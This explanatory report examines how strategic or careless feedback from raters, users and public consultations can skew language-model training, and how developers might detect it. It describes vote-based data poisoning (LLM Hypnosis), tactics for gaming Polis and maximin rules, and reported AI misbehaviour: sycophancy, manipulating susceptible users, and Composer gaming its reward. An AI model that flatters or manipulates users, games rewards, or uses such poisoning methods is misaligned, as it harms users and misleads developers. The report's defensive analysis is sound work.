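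A supplier that told its raters to misreport their preferences would risk losing its client, and any rater who received the instruction could report it. The developer could also detect the misreporting by including gold questions on the contested topic or by sending the same pairs to a second supplier. These checks are less useful if the developer's own guidelines are vague, because the supplier can present its instruction as a clarification.

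A manager who steers raters' answers is more likely to have a commercial reason than a political one. If her client judges her team by how often raters agree, she might tell them to choose the more cautious answer whenever they are unsure. The team's scores would improve, and the model would become more cautious, though nobody intended that.

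## Whether the threat grows when users' feedback trains the model

A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products can have its staff ask about those products and vote on the answers, which is easier than bribing a supplier of raters. Those votes can change the model only if the developer trains on them, and several developers do so or reserve the right to.

### Which developers train on users' feedback

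According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on people's conversations with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets out similar terms for consumers. If a user votes on an answer, Anthropic keeps the conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Until September 2025, it trained on consumers' other chats only if they opted in, but it now does so unless they opt out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). By default, Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' chats, but it may use those on which their staff vote, though an organisation can disable the voting buttons.

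Google lets people stop it from using their chats to improve its models. But if someone who has done so submits feedback on Gemini, Google collects the vote and up to 24 hours of chats for context, according to the answers, updated in August 2026, that accompany its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Microsoft announced in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that its Copilot models can learn from pooled thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Consumers can stop Microsoft from training on their conversations.

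Most of these terms only establish what a company may do, not how much weight a vote gets or whether a particular model learned from votes at all. Cursor, a code editor company, has been more specific. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor rewards the model when users accept its suggestions and penalises it when they reject them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar method for Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks. Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, after testing it. Users train both models by working, without pressing a feedback button.

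The companies' published descriptions of filtering mostly concern privacy. OpenAI reduces the personal information in its training data and, according to *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, also removes duplicates and filters spam out of web pages. Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 it also lists deduplication and "classification", which could mean many things. None of this is clearly a check on whether votes are sincere, though a company with such a check would have good reason not to describe it.

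Google uses trained teams to review users' feedback. Its reviewers also judge whether answers in a sample of chats were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. This is compatible with Google's statement to the Guardian that raters' scores don't directly affect its models, because that statement was about scores and not rewritten answers. A reviewer could reject a thumbs-up on an obviously false claim, but would have more trouble with a thumbs-up on a one-sided answer about wind farms.

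Some privacy protections make manipulation harder to notice. Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback before using it and doesn't combine the feedback with that user's other conversations. Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. The people who train the model may then be unable to tell that 40 votes came from one person, unless someone counted votes per account before removing the IDs.

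### What users can do that raters can't

Users meet the first of the four conditions for strategic misreporting, a stake in the model's answers, more easily than raters do. Most paid raters have no such stake. A heat pump manufacturer, however, gains customers if a chatbot recommends its pumps, and it can pay someone to vote on answers all day. A political campaign has a similar interest in what a chatbot tells voters about its candidate. Fans of a singer or a football club may misreport just to see their side win.

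Users also choose the topic. A rater who judges 5,800 pairs in ten weeks might see 58 about wind power, while a user can ask 58 questions about wind power in an afternoon. The user can also word her prompts to make the answer she wants to reward more likely to appear, which an ordinary rater can't do.

A user who gives misleading feedback to change a model knows whose model it is, which raters on Outlier often don't. But she can't find out how much her feedback counted, or separate its effect from everything else that changed in the next version.

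The penalty for getting caught is also much smaller for users. A rater might lose ten weeks' pay, about $4,000, while a user on a free plan might lose her account and can try to open another. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that developers can't easily test users with gold questions either, because they don't control what users ask and can't make them judge the same thing twice.

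An honest vote is also harder to define for users than for raters, because raters get instructions, while a thumbs-up button doesn't specify what users should judge. A wind power enthusiast who approves every answer that favours wind power may be reporting what she likes. She misreports only when she approves answers she thinks are bad or rejects ones she thinks are good. A developer would find it hard to tell which she is doing.

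### How many votes it would take

Users have much less influence than raters on popular questions, because so many other people vote on them. To overturn a majority, a group has to cast more votes than the margin. If 100 honest votes split 70–30 in favour of answer A, it takes 41 votes to put B ahead. At one vote a minute, one person could cast them in under an hour. If a million honest votes split the same way, it takes just over 400,000 votes, which at the same rate would take one person more than three years of full-time work.

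These figures are only a rough guide because they treat every vote as a choice between two answers. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, but a thumbs-up rates only one.

A campaign's influence depends on how many people vote, which may be far fewer than the number who ask. Suppose 100,000 people ask the question, 400 of them belong to a campaign, and 1% of the rest vote (an invented rate). Those 996 ordinary votes split 70–30 for A, a margin of about 398. If all 400 campaign members vote for B, B narrowly wins. A campaign can therefore overturn a large majority of ordinary voters with only 0.4% of the users.

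If the developer counts only one vote per account on each question, one person acting alone would need 400 accounts, but a company with 400 employees could do this without any false accounts. Chatbot accounts can be free, whereas one seller wanted $70 for a rater's account, though a phone check at sign-up would add some cost and trouble.

Some training rules make a small group more powerful. In a simplified example from Cursor, the model earns 0.75 points when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets nothing when it makes no suggestion. On average, it gains from making a suggestion only if users accept it more than 25% of the time. If programmers accepted suggestions to use a certain piece of software 20% of the time, the model would learn not to make them. But if slightly over 6% of the reactions came from people who always accepted, the acceptance rate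 would pass 25%, and the model would learn to suggest the software to everyone in the same situation.

Cursor's actual rule is more complicated, and 6% is a lot of reactions if the software is popular. Someone making 10,000 requests a day would account for only 0.0025% of Tab's traffic. The maker of a little-used product would have a better chance. Accepting a bad suggestion also wastes an ordinary programmer's time, because she has to undo it, so few would do it for long without being paid.

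### How sincere votes made ChatGPT flatter its users

Users can also damage a model without trying to. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

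OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and in line with its Model Spec. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

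A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and users' votes score the flattering answer 1 point higher. If the model starts out giving both equally often and $\beta$ is 0.5, training on the main signal alone makes it give the candid answer 88% of the time. If the votes get a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer's lead shrinks to 0.6 points and the model gives it 77% of the time. With equal weights, the two signals cancel out and the model still gives each answer half the time. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used.

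The votes are probably only part of the explanation. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and added newer data. OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally did.

OpenAI then tested the update on a small number of users, partly by looking at their votes, and these users liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went ahead because of the users' response. OpenAI had relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to check it, so the test was poorly suited to finding sycophantic answers that users liked.

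The same weakness would help a campaign. If OpenAI drew 10,000 test users at random from the 100,000 in the earlier example, it could expect about 40 campaigners and 100 other voters. The campaign would have the same share of the votes in the test as in the training data, so the change it had caused would probably pass the test.

By Sunday, April 27, two days after the release, OpenAI could see there was a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over such problems, even when votes are favorable.

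In its account, OpenAI doesn't attribute any of this to insincere voting. People apparently approved of answers they enjoyed, so a strategyproof aggregation rule, which protects only against misreporting, wouldn't have prevented the problem. The episode does show that pooled votes can change how a model responds to everyone, and that a developer can quickly notice a change that affects most conversations. A slant in answers about a single product might go unnoticed for much longer.

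### An experiment with malicious votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could plant a false claim in a model using only prompts and votes on the model's answers. This user couldn't write or edit the answers, whereas the attackers in *Best-of-Venom* also supplied them. The researchers mixed simulated attacker votes with ordinary feedback from a public dataset and used the mixture to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used KTO, a training method that suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes because it takes single answers marked good or bad.

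In the main test, 200 of the 2,000 training items were malicious and promoted a false claim about an invented animal. The model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

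Hillel and colleagues also tested false financial news. They mixed 100 malicious votes, which one person could cast in an afternoon, with 10,000 ordinary ones. The malicious votes roughly doubled how often the model chose the false headline, from 34% to 73%.

People rarely ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, though, and the attack was much less effective when the model answered in its own words. With up to 2,000 malicious items in a dataset of 5,000, the model still gave its usual answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious items out of 10,000, it gave the planted claim in 16% of its answers. When the researchers put the false claims directly into the training data, which no ordinary user could do, the model repeated them in 93% of free-form answers.

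Computer code was easier to corrupt. When 200 of its 2,000 training items were malicious, the model used an insecure way of connecting to a website in 60% of its free-form solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is harder to make a model assert a new fact than to make it favour something it can already do.

The training method also made a large difference. With Direct Preference Optimization, the figures were only 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in free-form answers. The paper calls these effects comparable to those under KTO, but they look much weaker than KTO's 51% to 65%. A developer's choice of training method may therefore matter as much as the number of malicious votes, at least for small models.

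Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of malicious votes, not their share, and suggest that ordinary votes don't counteract the attack because they concern other things. The attacker supplies nearly all the votes on the invented animal, just as with a trigger phrase. If thousands of honest users had also asked about the financial news and voted for the true answer, 100 false votes would probably have achieved far less, though the experiment didn't test this.

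The experiment suggests that a deployed model would be most exposed to attackers who use their votes to promote an obscure commercial product. A model readily recommends products, and hardly anyone else votes on that one. The people most likely to try this also have the clearest financial motive. A model can already produce a one-sided answer about wind farms, which makes such an answer easier to reinforce, but many honest users may vote on the same question. An invented fact attracts few honest votes but is hard to get into free-form answers.

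Hillel and colleagues didn't train a commercial model. They tested only whether GPT-5 would produce the kind of answer the attacker wants to reward, and it did about 43% of the time. Commercial developers may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't evaluate, and a reviewer or an automated filter might flag the unusual conversations the attack requires. The results show that votes alone can plant some behaviours in a small model, but not how many votes it would take to change ChatGPT or Claude.

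### When the model learns to exploit its users

Training on users' feedback also creates the opposite danger, that the model learns to manipulate users. In an early study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, the users discussed problems such as the temptation to take drugs. Some approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, and the chatbot learned to do so.

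The chatbot learned to give harmful answers to susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of all users. It identified them from clues in the information it had about them, and it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, because the harmful answers appeared only with the susceptible users.

The obvious remedies helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This reduced some of the harm, but in one setting it produced a subtler kind. When attempts to book a ticket kept failing, the chatbot trained with the filter learned to talk users out of the trip instead of falsely telling them that the booking had succeeded.

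Other AI models played all the users, and the researchers designed the settings to reward bad behaviour, so the study can't show how often real users reward such answers. The developers of Composer have since reported milder cases of a model exploiting a reward in a real product. Composer learned to issue a broken command on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers discarded such cases instead of penalising them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Users weren't trying to manipulate anything in either case, and the developers fixed both problems.

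The susceptible users in the simulation voted sincerely, and the model learned to identify them without help. A developer who finds that odd votes have shaped a model shouldn't assume that somebody planned it. Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer.

The same ability to distinguish between users could weaken a campaign. If the model can recognise wind power campaigners from their chats, it may learn to give them the one-sided answer and everyone else the balanced one. The one-sided answers would get high approval scores, but the people the campaigners hoped to reach would see almost no change. To avoid this, the campaigners would have to make their chats look like ordinary users' chats. However, Williams and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could deliberately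 train a model to behave badly only with people who share her profile, which might matter if she wants dangerous help for herself.

### Judging users by the quality of their votes

Since gold questions don't suit users, Cai and Li propose that the developer estimate how carefully each user votes by asking her to compare answers from a stronger model and a weaker one. A careful user should choose the stronger model's answer more often than someone who clicks at random. The developer then trains only on votes from users who seem careful.

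In their model, a user's probability of choosing the stronger model's answer is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is how often fully careful people choose it and $\eta$ is her attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for complete care. If $\mu$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user should choose the stronger model in 37 of 50 comparisons, while a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 should choose it in about 27.

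Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. They kept the 80% who looked most attentive. The model trained on those users' votes had a win rate against the untrained model 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the model trained on everyone's votes. The method can't help if the two models being compared are equally good, because careful and careless users then look alike. It also assumes that every user faces the same $\mu$ and that the developer knows it. Otherwise, a careful user whose questions produce close contests ($\mu = 0.6$) looks exactly like a careless one whose questions are easy ($\mu = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$).

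The method would catch a user who always votes for the worse answer, but not one who is more selective. Suppose five of a user's 50 comparisons concern wind power, and she always chooses the answer that favours it, whichever model wrote it. If she votes honestly on the other 45, she can expect to choose the stronger model in about 36 of them, and her estimated attentiveness would be 0.9. An honest user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers, however, would look careless, and the developer would discard her votes.

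The method might do more against false accounts. A single vote from a new account is almost no evidence that the user is attentive, so a developer could ignore the account's votes until it has built up a record. If that took 20 votes, a person with 400 accounts would have to cast 8,000 votes before every account counted, which is about 133 hours of work at a vote a minute. But the developer would also ignore most people who vote only now and then, and it would have to link each user's votes together, which may be difficult under privacy rules like Anthropic's.

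Cai and Li also suggest rewarding attentive users with credit points or badges. That might encourage people to read both answers before voting, but it would also give users, who currently have no rewards to game, a reason to open accounts and vote the way the developer expects.

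## Whether the threat grows when the public is asked to set the rules

Only a few public consultations have influenced how language models are trained, but a rule chosen in one can apply to millions of answers.

### The consultations so far

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people who had never heard of generative AI. Using software called Polis, participants could agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, a participant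 could add a statement. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything off the subject.

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own list of principles. This put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful."

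Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their principles. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased on all nine social dimensions tested and about as capable. It was a research model, but Anthropic reported in its 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added a principle from this work about accessibility for people with disabilities.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a less direct method. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four answers to each prompt by their own preference and explaining their choices. They did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI searched the largest disagreements for possible changes to the Spec, partly by having a model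 propose changes and keep those that raised agreement with the participants. OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. Earlier pilot studies, also with around 1,000 people, had informed some of the changes announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

In January 2026, OpenAI published more data from the 2025 participants in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Participants had also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write their own. The public dataset is meant for measuring how well a model's answers match what participants wanted. Hitzig and colleagues present it as a tool for diagnosis and debate, and do not report training a model on it.

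### Why the theory fits better here

The theory assumes that people are asked what they want. A public consultation does ask them this, but a paid rater may be told to set her own preference aside.

Participants can also know what their votes are for. Anthropic's participants were told on the web page that their answers would become rules for training a chatbot, and a description of the Polis scoring method was already public. They couldn't have known the cut-off, since it depended on how everybody voted. But Huang and colleagues have since published the cut-off and the anonymised votes, so a campaign preparing for a similar consultation could study both. OpenAI's participants had less information, because they ranked answers without seeing the document their rankings might change.

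Few people decide each rule. If participants had cast all their votes on the 275 surviving statements, each would have averaged about 139 votes. Suppose 70 people from each opinion group vote on a statement and 60 in each group agree. The statement scores 0.735 on these raw shares and passes. If one person switches from agree to disagree, it scores 0.722 and fails. A single vote can therefore decide whether a borderline principle reaches the model, whereas one rater in a pool of 40 only makes a given answer slightly less common.

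Statements also compete for places on the list, which gives participants a reason to misreport even without opinion groups. A participant who strongly favours one borderline statement can help it by rejecting others that she mildly likes. A separate yes-or-no vote on each statement, with a fixed pass mark, would remove that incentive for people who care about each statement independently.

The scoring rule in *CoVal*'s fuller version gives exaggeration more weight. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that 16 people rate 4 on average scores 8. A criterion that a participant writes herself is seen and rated only by her, so if she gives it 10, it scores 10. One person who overstates how much she cares can therefore outweigh 16 who answer moderately. Hitzig and colleagues remove unclear or irrelevant criteria, but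 a clear, relevant criterion with an inflated rating would remain. A developer that wanted to train on these scores would need a different formula.

A principle that applies widely may still have limited influence, though. Anthropic's experiment trained the model on all the selected principles without ranking them and left it to resolve conflicts between them. If someone managed to add "recommend wind power", it would compete with principles about balance. The principles that apply most widely also tend to be vague, such as being as objective as possible, so they would do little for a campaign. A specific principle would help a campaign more but would attract more opposition.

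Participants also agreed about most things. On the median statement in Anthropic's consultation, the winning side led by 75 percentage points. Lying has little effect on a statement that nearly everyone supports, so the risk is mostly in the contested ones.

### How protecting the worst-off rewards a false complaint

A consultation that only counts votes can ignore minorities, so organisers may prefer a rule that protects them, such as the maximin rule. This rule chooses the option that is best for whoever likes it least. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a two-person example to show how such a rule can reward misreporting.

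As in their earlier example, answer *a* has features (1/2, 1/2) for detail and warmth, and answer *b* has (3/4, 0). The first person again cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), but the second now cares about both equally, with weights (1/2, 1/2).

| | Answer *a* | Answer *b* |
|---|---|---|
| First person's true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second person's true utility | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Lower of the two, if both are honest | **1/2** | 3/8 |
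| First person's utility as reported with weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Lower of the two, after her misreport | 0 | **3/8** |

If both are honest, the rule chooses *a*, because nobody gets less than 1/2. The first person then claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail. Her false report makes *a* look worthless to her, so the rule protects her by choosing *b*. Her true utility rises by 1/4 and the second person's falls by 1/8.

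A smaller lie would also work, since any reported dislike of warmth more than a quarter as strong as her taste for detail is enough. The lie also raises the pair's combined utility from 1 to 9/8, so a rule that maximised the total would have chosen *b* even without it. Her misreport removes the protection that the maximin rule was meant to give the second person.

He could respond by falsely reporting weights of (−1, 2), so that *b* appeared to leave him with −3/4 and the rule chose *a* again. She could then claim an even stronger dislike of warmth. Each of them gains by appearing to be the one the other's choice would hurt most, and a limit on the size of the reported weights only determines how far they can exaggerate.

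Softer protections have a similar weakness. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat maximin as a special case of a broader family of methods that seek the greatest total benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. If the developer learns about harm only from what people report, a person can push an option they dislike over the limit by overstating how much it would harm them.

### Posing as a member of another group

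The Polis score protects minorities by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement, so a statement needs support in both groups, however small one is. If one group has 800 members and the other 200, a single vote changes the smaller group's level of agreement four times as much as it would change the larger group's. A participant may therefore gain by getting herself counted in the smaller group.

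Polis groups people by their votes, so she can do this by voting as the smaller group does on other statements. Suppose 1,000 people vote on the statement that the AI should give a clear recommendation when a user asks for one, and 90% of each group agrees. Then 35 opponents from the larger group pose as members of the smaller one.

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody votes honestly | 720 of 800 agree (90%) | 180 of 200 agree (90%) | 0.81, passes |
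| 35 opponents pose as members of the smaller group | 720 of 765 agree (94%) | 180 of 235 agree (77%) | 0.72, fails |

The statement still has the support of 900 people in 1,000. The 35 opponents lied only about other statements, so an organiser who looked for false votes on this one would find none.

Getting an unpopular statement through takes more people. If 90% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, its score is 0.63, and 138 supporters would have to pose as members of the smaller group to lift it past the cut-off. Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates makes blocking a statement much easier than getting one through, which helps a company that wants to keep a rule out, such as one against recommending products for money.

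To pose, however, participants have to vote against their real views on the statements that separate the groups, and those votes count too. They also need to know what separates the groups before the voting ends. The calculation assumes that they succeed without altering the groups, but their votes help determine where Polis draws the boundary, and a bloc with an odd mixture of opinions might end up in a group it didn't intend to join. In Anthropic's consultation, participants voted on fewer than 40 statements each on average, so some might never have seen the one they wanted to block.

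Huang and colleagues describe no attempt to game the score. There appears to be no documented case of anyone posing as a member of another opinion group to change an AI model's rules. But the method has been used for this purpose so rarely that the lack of a case is weak evidence of what would happen if more were at stake.

### What organised groups have done elsewhere

Public consultations on other subjects have attracted large-scale manipulation. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net-neutrality rules, which prevented internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

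The broadband industry had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments, most of them in the names of real people who had not consented. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software to submit over 7.7 million comments under invented names. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. The companies had paid for contractors to recruit supporters, but the contractors made up or copied the responses. The campaign therefore combined the industry's political motive with a form of pay-gaming by contractors who wanted to be paid for work they hadn't done.

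The case is strong evidence of motive, because the industry paid for the appearance of public support even though the FCC doesn't count comments as votes. But net neutrality affected the income of an entire industry, and no AI consultation has yet had that much at stake. The fake comments also came through a website that accepted comments from anyone, and they used false identities to express preferences that the industry and the student probably did hold.

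Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, is closer to Polis in design. Volunteers write notes correcting posts and rate one another's notes helpful or unhelpful. X generally publishes a note only if people who have usually disagreed in the past both find it helpful. *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) found that volunteers were more likely to rate a note unhelpful if its writer held opposing political views. They may have done this strategically or out of sincere distrust. Some contributors told Wired in 2023 that groups of volunteers were coordinating their votes. That is better evidence of intent, though it relies on the contributors' word.

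*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong et al., 2025) uses simulations to test what such groups could achieve. Bad-faith raters who made up 5 to 20% of the total could block the publication of helpful notes they targeted. This fits the Polis example, in which a few per cent of participants could block a popular statement. A simulation can't show how often anybody does this on X, where the company can also remove accounts and adjust its method.

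### Choosing participants at random

A campaign can't fill a consultation with its members if the organisers choose who takes part. If a campaign has a million members among roughly 260 million American adults, a random sample of 1,002 adults would contain about four of them, and the chance of drawing the 35 needed in the Polis example is practically zero. In an open consultation of the same size, the campaign could find 35 volunteers with one email.

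Random selection also prevents a campaign from making a fringe view look popular by turning out its members in large numbers. No test for lying would catch this if the members all voted sincerely, but the result would misrepresent the public as badly as misreporting would.

Anthropic's participants came through a survey company rather than from a true random sample. They matched the population on four characteristics, which didn't include political opinions or group membership. A determined campaign could tell its members to sign up with survey companies, though most would never be invited to the right survey. The screening question also gave people who wanted to take part a reason to claim they had heard of generative AI.

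Random assignment of tasks gives further protection. The 2025 participants ranked answers to nearly 1,000 prompts, with about 17 people on each, so nine people acting together could outvote the others on a single prompt. But if 20 of the 1,000 participants belonged to a campaign, each prompt would have an average of only about 0.3 campaigners. The campaigners could still push in the same direction on every prompt they saw, with 2% of the total influence.

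Organisers can also ask new people whether they agree with the result. Hitzig and colleagues tested their criteria on 297 new participants. When two answers had different scores, these participants preferred the higher-scoring one slightly more than 60% of the time. The researchers wanted to see whether the criteria worked for new people, but if a campaign had distorted the original ratings, the new participants might have agreed with the scores less often.

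### Identity checks and deliberation

An open consultation needs some way to stop one person from voting many times. Checking identity documents would have stopped the student with millions of invented names, and confirming each comment with the person named on it would have exposed the industry's contractors. Neither check would stop 35 real people from voting dishonestly. Such checks may also put off people who don't want an AI company to know their political views. Anthropic's organisers identified participants only by a random number, for privacy, and relied on the survey company to recruit them.

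Deliberation, in which participants discuss a question before they vote, makes some lies harder to maintain. A person who claims that warm answers harm her would have to explain why to people who can question her. Huang and colleagues suggest it for a different reason, to produce a more considered public view. Deliberation also has risks, since participants can form alliances even if they have just met, and a skilled advocate can persuade others without lying.

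OpenAI's request for written explanations is a weaker version of the same safeguard. In one of its procedures, an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported a proposed change. A participant who ranked answers dishonestly would have needed a plausible reason for each choice. Inventing 20 reasons takes effort, but a chatbot can write them in minutes.

### The developer's power to reject the result

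No consultation so far has bound a developer. If a campaign swung the vote, the company could refuse to follow the result, so manipulators can expect to gain less. OpenAI states that staff weighed participants' preferences against its safety policy, practical limits and risks that the data couldn't show, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation. OpenAI is also less likely to accept changes to its highest-priority rules.

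According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), participants favoured letting the model write erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI adopted neither proposal. Political campaigns would like a chatbot that tailors messages, so refusing was a sensible precaution. But nothing suggests that participants were insincere. They judged individual answers and may not have considered what would happen if thousands of campaigns used the same feature. OpenAI dealt with that risk by overruling a majority that was, as far as anyone knows, honest.

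The same power weakens the public's say. A company that can discard a manipulated result can also discard an honest one that would cost it money, and outsiders may be unable to tell which it discarded. Coyne considers a binding commitment necessary for real authority. Without one, a consultation is closer to a survey, and participants have less reason to lie or to answer carefully.

Organisers also make choices before any formal veto. Anthropic's team decided which statements were irrelevant and how to reword the rest. OpenAI chose the prompts and did not check its final proposals with participants. Each of these choices can filter out a campaign's work but can also introduce the organisers' own preferences. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They had several people make the merging decisions independently, then settle their differences by consensus.

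A developer could limit its discretion by announcing in advance the grounds on which it may reject a result, and publishing its reasons each time it rejects one. It would still be protected against a rule that made its model dangerous, but it would be less protected against a campaign that won a harmless but unrepresentative rule. It would therefore have to rely more on how it selected the participants.

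## How to check rating data for strategic misreporting

Suppose two raters always choose the answer that recommends wind power. One thinks such answers help users most. The other thinks balanced answers are better but wants the model to promote wind power. If they judge the same pairs, they produce the same ratings, so no statistical test on those ratings can tell them apart.

Kleine Buening and colleagues define a strategic rater as someone who answers the way an honest person with different preferences would. Collecting more of her ratings therefore gives the developer a more precise estimate of the preferences she is pretending to have, but no estimate of her real ones.

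To tell the two raters apart, a developer needs information from outside the ratings. It might know what she thought before she had a reason to lie, for instance from an earlier survey. It might find messages about a plan, or payments from a wind company. It can also change what her answers are used for and see whether her answers change.

Sometimes the developer doesn't need to know her motive. If the instructions clearly require a balanced answer, both raters have broken them, and the developer can correct both sets of ratings. The motive matters most when the developer asks raters for their own preferences, because then only one of the two has done anything wrong.

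### Repeated hidden items

A developer can show a rater the same pair twice, some time apart, and compare her choices. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues prefer this consistency check to expert review. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, most pairs were close calls, so an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 of each rater's choices to judge her reliably.

Suppose a careful rater repeats her choice 95% of the time when shown the same pair again, and a rater who clicks at random repeats it half the time. A rater who reads 80% of her tasks and guesses the rest will repeat 86% of her choices. With 100 repeated pairs and a pass mark of 91 matching choices, the check fails about 3% of careful raters and passes about 9% of those who read only 80% of their tasks.

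Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest a cheaper version in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. A developer repeats 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collects at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 job. Twenty repeats are enough to expose a rater who clicks at random, because she will give the same answer twice on about 10 of them, compared with 19 for a careful rater. A rater who reads 80% of her tasks and clicks at random on the rest will repeat her answer about 17 times, which is too close to 19 to identify her from 20 repeats.

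A strategic misreporter with a fixed agenda passes easily, so this check is no test of honesty.

### Gold questions

Vendors already use gold questions to decide who gets paid or keeps working. Their weakness is how developers choose them. Liu and colleagues use a reward model to pick the pairs it is most certain about, and suggest that experts then review them. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model agreed with people on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. This is a good way to find questions that expose careless raters, but it leaves out the contested questions needed to catch strategic ones.

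Suppose a developer uses its guidelines to write 30 gold questions about energy policy, each with one answer that clearly breaks the rule on neutrality, and mixes them into the raters' work. If honest raters reject that answer 85% of the time and a strategic rater rejects it 40% of the time, an honest rater will get about 25 right and the strategic rater about 12. The gap is far too large to be luck, but it could still come from a misunderstanding, so the developer can explain the rule and test her again. A rater who had misread the rule will probably improve, and so will a strategic rater who realises that the developer is watching. But the strategic rater will then have stopped doing damage, at least on questions that look like the test.

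Gold questions can't help with issues the guidelines don't cover, because there is no accepted answer to test raters against. Weighting raters by their accuracy is impossible there for the same reason.

### Errors that several raters share

Comparing raters with one another can expose collusion, but not a rater who misreports alone. It also produces false alarms because there are so many pairs to compare. In a pool of 40 raters there are 780 pairs, so if each innocent pair has a 1% chance of looking suspicious, the developer will flag about eight pairs when nobody has colluded. In a pool of 227, it will flag more than 250.

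A match is therefore only a reason to look at logins, payment details and messages, which can show whether the raters are connected.

### Retraining without one rater

A developer can measure a rater's influence by retraining the model without her data and seeing what changes, but this doesn't show why she gave those ratings.

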